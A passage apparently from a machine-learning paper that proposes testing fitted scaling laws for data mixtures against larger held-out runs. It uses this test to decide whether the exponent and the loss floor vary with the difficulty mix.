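The deciding test would be to predict larger runs that none of the fits used, such as one run of 128,000 examples for each mix and base model. This is four times the largest fitted size and adds 18 runs, or 36 with an equivalent set at fixed tokens. Predictions this far beyond the fitted data can be badly wrong. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), for example, power laws fitted to small pre-training runs gave the wrong trends for two domains when the data grew tenfold. If the version with the same exponent b and floor E for every mix predicted the larger runs worse than the other versions did, by more than the variation between seeds, b or E would have to depend on the difficulty mix.
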